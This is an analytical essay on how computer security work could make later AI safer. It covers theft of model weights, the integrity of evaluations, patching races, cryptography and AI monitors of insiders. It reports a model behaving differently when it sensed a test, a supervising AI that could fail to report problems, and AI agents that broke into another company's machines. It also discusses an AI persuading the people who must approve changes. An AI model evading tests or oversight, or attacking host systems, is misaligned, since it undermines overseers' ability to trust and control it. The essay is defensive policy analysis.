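A test can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. When Apollo Research evaluated a Claude model in 2026, the model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of its alignment. Better security would not have prevented this. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and if a supervising model misses a problem or chooses not to report it, the record will show nothing wrong.

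### Removing flaws that a hostile AI could exploit

A misaligned AI, or one under a criminal's control, can do more harm if it can break into other computers. In an online discussion about AI risk, a computer scientist asked how much safer AI would be if engineers had removed nearly all vulnerabilities from important software, including old systems.

One participant expected AI to surpass people at language and code while it was still clumsy in the physical world. Secure computers would then take away its main advantage, and it would need time to gain another because physical experiments are slow. Another participant doubted that security would matter except against AI systems of intermediate ability. They thought an AI as good at hacking as the rest of humanity combined could defeat any defence in wide use, while a much weaker one would probably not be deadly anyway.

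The events of July 2026 suggest that such systems exist. OpenAI's agents could find unknown flaws and take over another company's machines, but they also set off alarms, and most of their actions achieved nothing. A better-secured package server could well have stopped them. This security work is worth more the longer AI stays in this range, and nobody knows how long that will be.

A third participant thought that the internet as a whole was nowhere near able to withstand a superintelligence, and that the useful work was in securing much smaller systems, such as test environments with few connections. This seems right, given how much effort it took to prove even the small seL4 kernel correct.

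Of the four routes, this one has the clearest benefit now, since criminals use the same flaws. How much it helps with later AI depends on the kind of repair. A patch for one bug stops helping when the program's owner retires it, but a memory-safe language keeps preventing memory errors in new code. A verified kernel enforces its rules on any program, so engineers can build one without knowing what kind of AI they will face.

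### Skills, institutions and habits

Ladish and Heim also want AI researchers to learn the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a clever opponent could make a system fail rather than focusing on making it work, as most engineers do. One example they give of someone without this habit is a developer who puts a code-writing model of unknown ability in Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, and considers the problem solved.

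If a tool that looks inside a model shows that the model is making statements it represents internally as false, the developer might train the model until the tool stops finding any. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to represent falsehoods in a form the tool misses, and the developer no longer has a way to tell which.

Such habits of thought could plausibly carry over to alignment research, but there is little evidence that teaching them produces better researchers. Ladish and Heim admit that the mindset is hard to learn and harder to teach. The growth of institutions is easier to observe. Ladish says Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Security practice elsewhere could improve a lot. *AI Security Priorities* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect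 cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

In June 2026, OpenAI staff dismissed an alarm two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows how much habits can matter. The company's new rule is to pause work when staff cannot quickly rule out a real problem. The rule costs little and would suit a far more capable model just as well, provided that people still follow it when a pause is expensive.

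### Two sets of priorities from 2026

*AI Security Priorities* ranks possible tasks by cost-effectiveness, based on their importance, their difficulty and how much people are already doing. After interviews with experts, 14 people at a workshop scored the tasks by importance, and seven others judged how hard each would be. Many of the most important tasks were expensive and needed governments, such as deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The cheaper ones were mostly groundwork, such as a shared library of guidance.

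The Singapore meeting covered AI safety as a whole and drew a broader group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. In 2026 the group gave society's resilience to failures and misuse its own section, because incidents were growing despite efforts to prevent them.

| Route to later safety | *AI Security Priorities* | Singapore meeting |
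|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | Deterrence of states, tamper-resistant hardware for weights, background checks | Safeguards for public weights that survive retraining |
| Protecting tests and oversight | Auditing methods, study of AI that attacks its own host machines | Secure access for outside testers, checks on AI that supervises AI |
| Removing exploitable flaws | AI that writes more secure code, proofs of security properties | AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching of critical infrastructure |
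| Skills and habits | Sharing of incident reports, plans for responding to incidents | Shared incident reporting, agreed risk thresholds |

Both groups favour sharing incident reports, which *AI Security Priorities* ranks near the top for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These are expert opinions, and no one has measured how much any of the tasks would make later AI safer. The Singapore group also noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers needed a stronger reason to use those methods, which more research would not have given them.

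### Whether faster AI favours attack or defence

In principle, progress could favour defenders. The Center for AI Safety points out that an ideal defender would build a system with no vulnerabilities, which even an ideal attacker could not break into. The difficulty is getting through the years before defenders can build such systems.

During those years, defenders race to find each flaw, write a fix and get it installed before attackers can find the flaw and build an exploit. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when AI speeds up some of these steps but not others.

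| Situation | Defenders find + fix + install | Attackers find + build an exploit | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 200 + 20 + 30 = 250 days | 280 + 20 = 300 days | Defenders, by 50 days |
| AI makes finding and exploiting ten times faster | 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 days | 28 + 2 = 30 days | Attackers, by 40 days |
| AI makes every step ten times faster | 20 + 2 + 3 = 25 days | 28 + 2 = 30 days | Defenders, by 5 days |

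In the middle row, AI helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws, but defenders still lose because fixing flaws and installing the fixes now take up most of their time. Much of the world's software was in this position in 2026. Open-source maintainers were receiving reports of flaws faster than they could fix them. Attackers could exploit a new flaw within hours, while owners often took weeks to install a fix.

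Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, likewise concludes that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. In August, Axios reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful claim that AI is helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years, which gives them a "defenders' window". Some signatories sell AI or security services, so they had a commercial interest in both the warning and the hopeful claim.

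The balance also varies between organizations. Microsoft can install a fix for a service like Copilot almost immediately because the service runs on its own servers. A hospital with old devices and no spare staff is much worse off. The computers that matter most for long-term AI safety belong to a few rich developers, who can install a fix within hours if they choose to. But these developers also attract the most capable attackers, which offsets some of this advantage.

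The number of flaws also matters. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-written code may spread insecure patterns faster than people can review them. If AI writes ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, there will be ten times as many flaws to find. Safer programming languages and machine-checked proofs could more than cancel this increase, but only if programmers and their AI tools use them.

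Cryptography has turned out to be less of an exception than the 2015 agenda suggested. Longer keys protect a cipher only if the attacker has no mathematical shortcut, and AI has begun to find shortcuts. Besides weakening HAWK in July 2026, Anthropic found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack did not affect the full version that people use. The news in December of weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today was more serious.

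Before that announcement, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers. The world was already replacing its older public-key methods, so AI could expose weak candidate replacements before anyone depended on them. Green made an exception for the case where AI solves all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on, but nothing announced so far comes close.

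So the 2015 judgement still has some merit. As far as the public knows, defenders found the December weaknesses first, and they have a replacement ready. But they still have to install it almost everywhere, which is the step they are worst at.

### Bad aims and persuasive machines

Security work does not change what an AI is trying to do, and people can still be persuaded. An AI that can talk an administrator into handing over a password does not need a software vulnerability. Several participants in the online discussion thought that people were the weakest part of any system, and one saw basically no chance that unhackable software would reduce the risk from AI.

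This is a good argument against relying on security alone, but security can limit how much one persuaded person can do. A reader of Ladish and Heim suggested that an AI developer should require several people to approve any change to its systems, enough to outnumber the spies it expects to have. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one approver. If it must persuade three, and their decisions are independent, its chance falls to 0.1%. In practice the same argument might work on all three, so it would help to show approvers the proposed change without the AI's case for it.

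Alignment research may also depend on security. Researchers need a safe place to study a model whose aims they do not yet know, and enough time to study it before someone else releases a copy. One commenter discussing Ladish and Heim called it an open question whether anyone could secure the development of human-level AI, and warned that if no one could, many alignment strategies would be ruled out.

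### Waiting for AI to make security cheap

Buck Shlegeris argued in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Redwood Research, 2024) that people who worry about the theft of powerful models forget that the developer will have powerful AI to guard them. His argument is mainly about insiders, since most outside attackers must first gain an insider's access.

An AI guard could read every command employees type and block the dangerous ones. It could do risky maintenance itself, so no employee would need the access. It could write the hundred lines of exact permissions that a single program may need, a job so tedious that few organisations outside the military bother. It could also investigate every odd event, while human staff have time for only a few. Even if a spy could fool the guard after many attempts, the company can dismiss the spy after the first failed one.

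If this is right, some current work, such as training large teams to review alerts by hand, will be wasted. Shlegeris was very unsure how much the measures would reduce the overall risk, and set aside the possibility that the AI guard was working against its owner. He also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* two years later, so the prospect of cheap security evidently didn't stop him from working on it.

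Delaying security work makes least sense when the protection is slow to build or the harm cannot be undone. Future AI cannot retrieve model weights stolen in 2026, and it may not be able to speed up the construction of a secure data centre much. An AI guard also needs reliable logs to read, permissions it can adjust, and protection from the models it watches, so a company with none of these could not start using one immediately. A guard's warning is useful only if people act on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

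### Tools that also serve attackers

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier argues that an AI that can find and fix flaws can also exploit them, just as doctors cannot learn to treat poisoning without also learning how to poison people. He thinks restrictions at the large companies might gain a few months at best, because open models that people run themselves will not have those restrictions.

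Companies are trying to use those months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned at first to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Such a head start helps if defenders can write and install fixes before it runs out, which they mostly could not do for open-source software in 2026.

The objection applies mainly to tools that find flaws and build exploits. A protected log, a memory-safe language or a tighter limit on an agent's permissions is almost useless to an attacker. Even a flaw-finding tool carries little risk when developers run it on their own code before release, because they can fix the flaws before anyone else runs the code.

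### Making unsafe systems easier to deploy

Better security could also cause harm by encouraging people to deploy AI that is unsafe for other reasons. The Singapore group says worries about agents' reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adopting them, and treats removing that obstacle as a benefit. Someone who thinks companies are deploying AI too fast might prefer to keep the obstacle.

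In the earlier example, perfect security lowered a system's yearly risk of causing serious harm from 1.38% to 1%. But if owners responded by deploying 38% more of these systems, the expected number of serious harms would be the same as before. This comparison leaves out the fact that the extra systems would presumably also do some good.

The objection that security work speeds up deployment is more worrying for some kinds of work than others. A defence against prompt injection makes an agent more attractive to buyers. Stronger protection for model weights mostly costs the developer money and slows its staff down, so it is unlikely to speed up deployment much. Honest test results could delay a release, as they did when OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1. The sensible response is to keep separate requirements for a system's own behaviour, so that good security is never enough on its own to get it approved.

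### Spending the money on alignment instead

Suppose a good outcome requires that the leading developer's AI has safe aims (probability A) and that no reckless group steals it first (probability S). If the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is A × S. When A is 30% and S is 80%, raising A by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to that chance, while raising S by one point adds only 0.3. If the values are reversed, security is the better investment. People therefore have more reason to spend on alignment if they are pessimistic about it, and on preventing theft if they think alignment is nearly solved.

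The answer also depends on what security costs. Ladish called protecting weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no fundamental scientific discovery, but guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, that is $10 billion. Russell and colleagues compared research on long-term safety to home insurance, which people buy even though their house probably won't burn down. That is a good argument for modest spending, but not for spending a third of the budget.

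Security work and alignment research compete for money less than they appear to. Banks, cloud providers and AI companies already pay for a great deal of security because break-ins cost them money, and if they spent less on it, they would not give the savings to alignment researchers. Charities and public research funds do have to choose between the two. They can do the most good by funding security work that companies have too little incentive to pay for, such as protection against the most capable states or secure access for outside testers.

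### What holds up under most of these objections

Protecting logs and test results has the strongest case, because investigators need them today, a future AI guard would need them too, and they give attackers almost no help. The case is nearly as strong for limiting what agents can do and for removing whole classes of flaw, although both may encourage deployment. Clear rules about who must stop a test when an alarm sounds take so little effort that they are worth having almost regardless of how likely they are to help.

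Advanced protection for model weights is less certain to help. It takes years to develop, which is a reason to start now, but it will gain little time if open models stay only a few months behind.

Hunting for individual flaws in old software is the kind of security work that is hardest to justify as a way to make later AI safer. It protects hospitals and banks today, which is reason enough for their owners to pay for it. But AI is making the search cheaper, owners will eventually replace much of the software, and each discovery is dangerous until someone installs the fix. A funder who cares mostly about later AI would do better to pay open-source maintainers to fix the flaws AI has already found.
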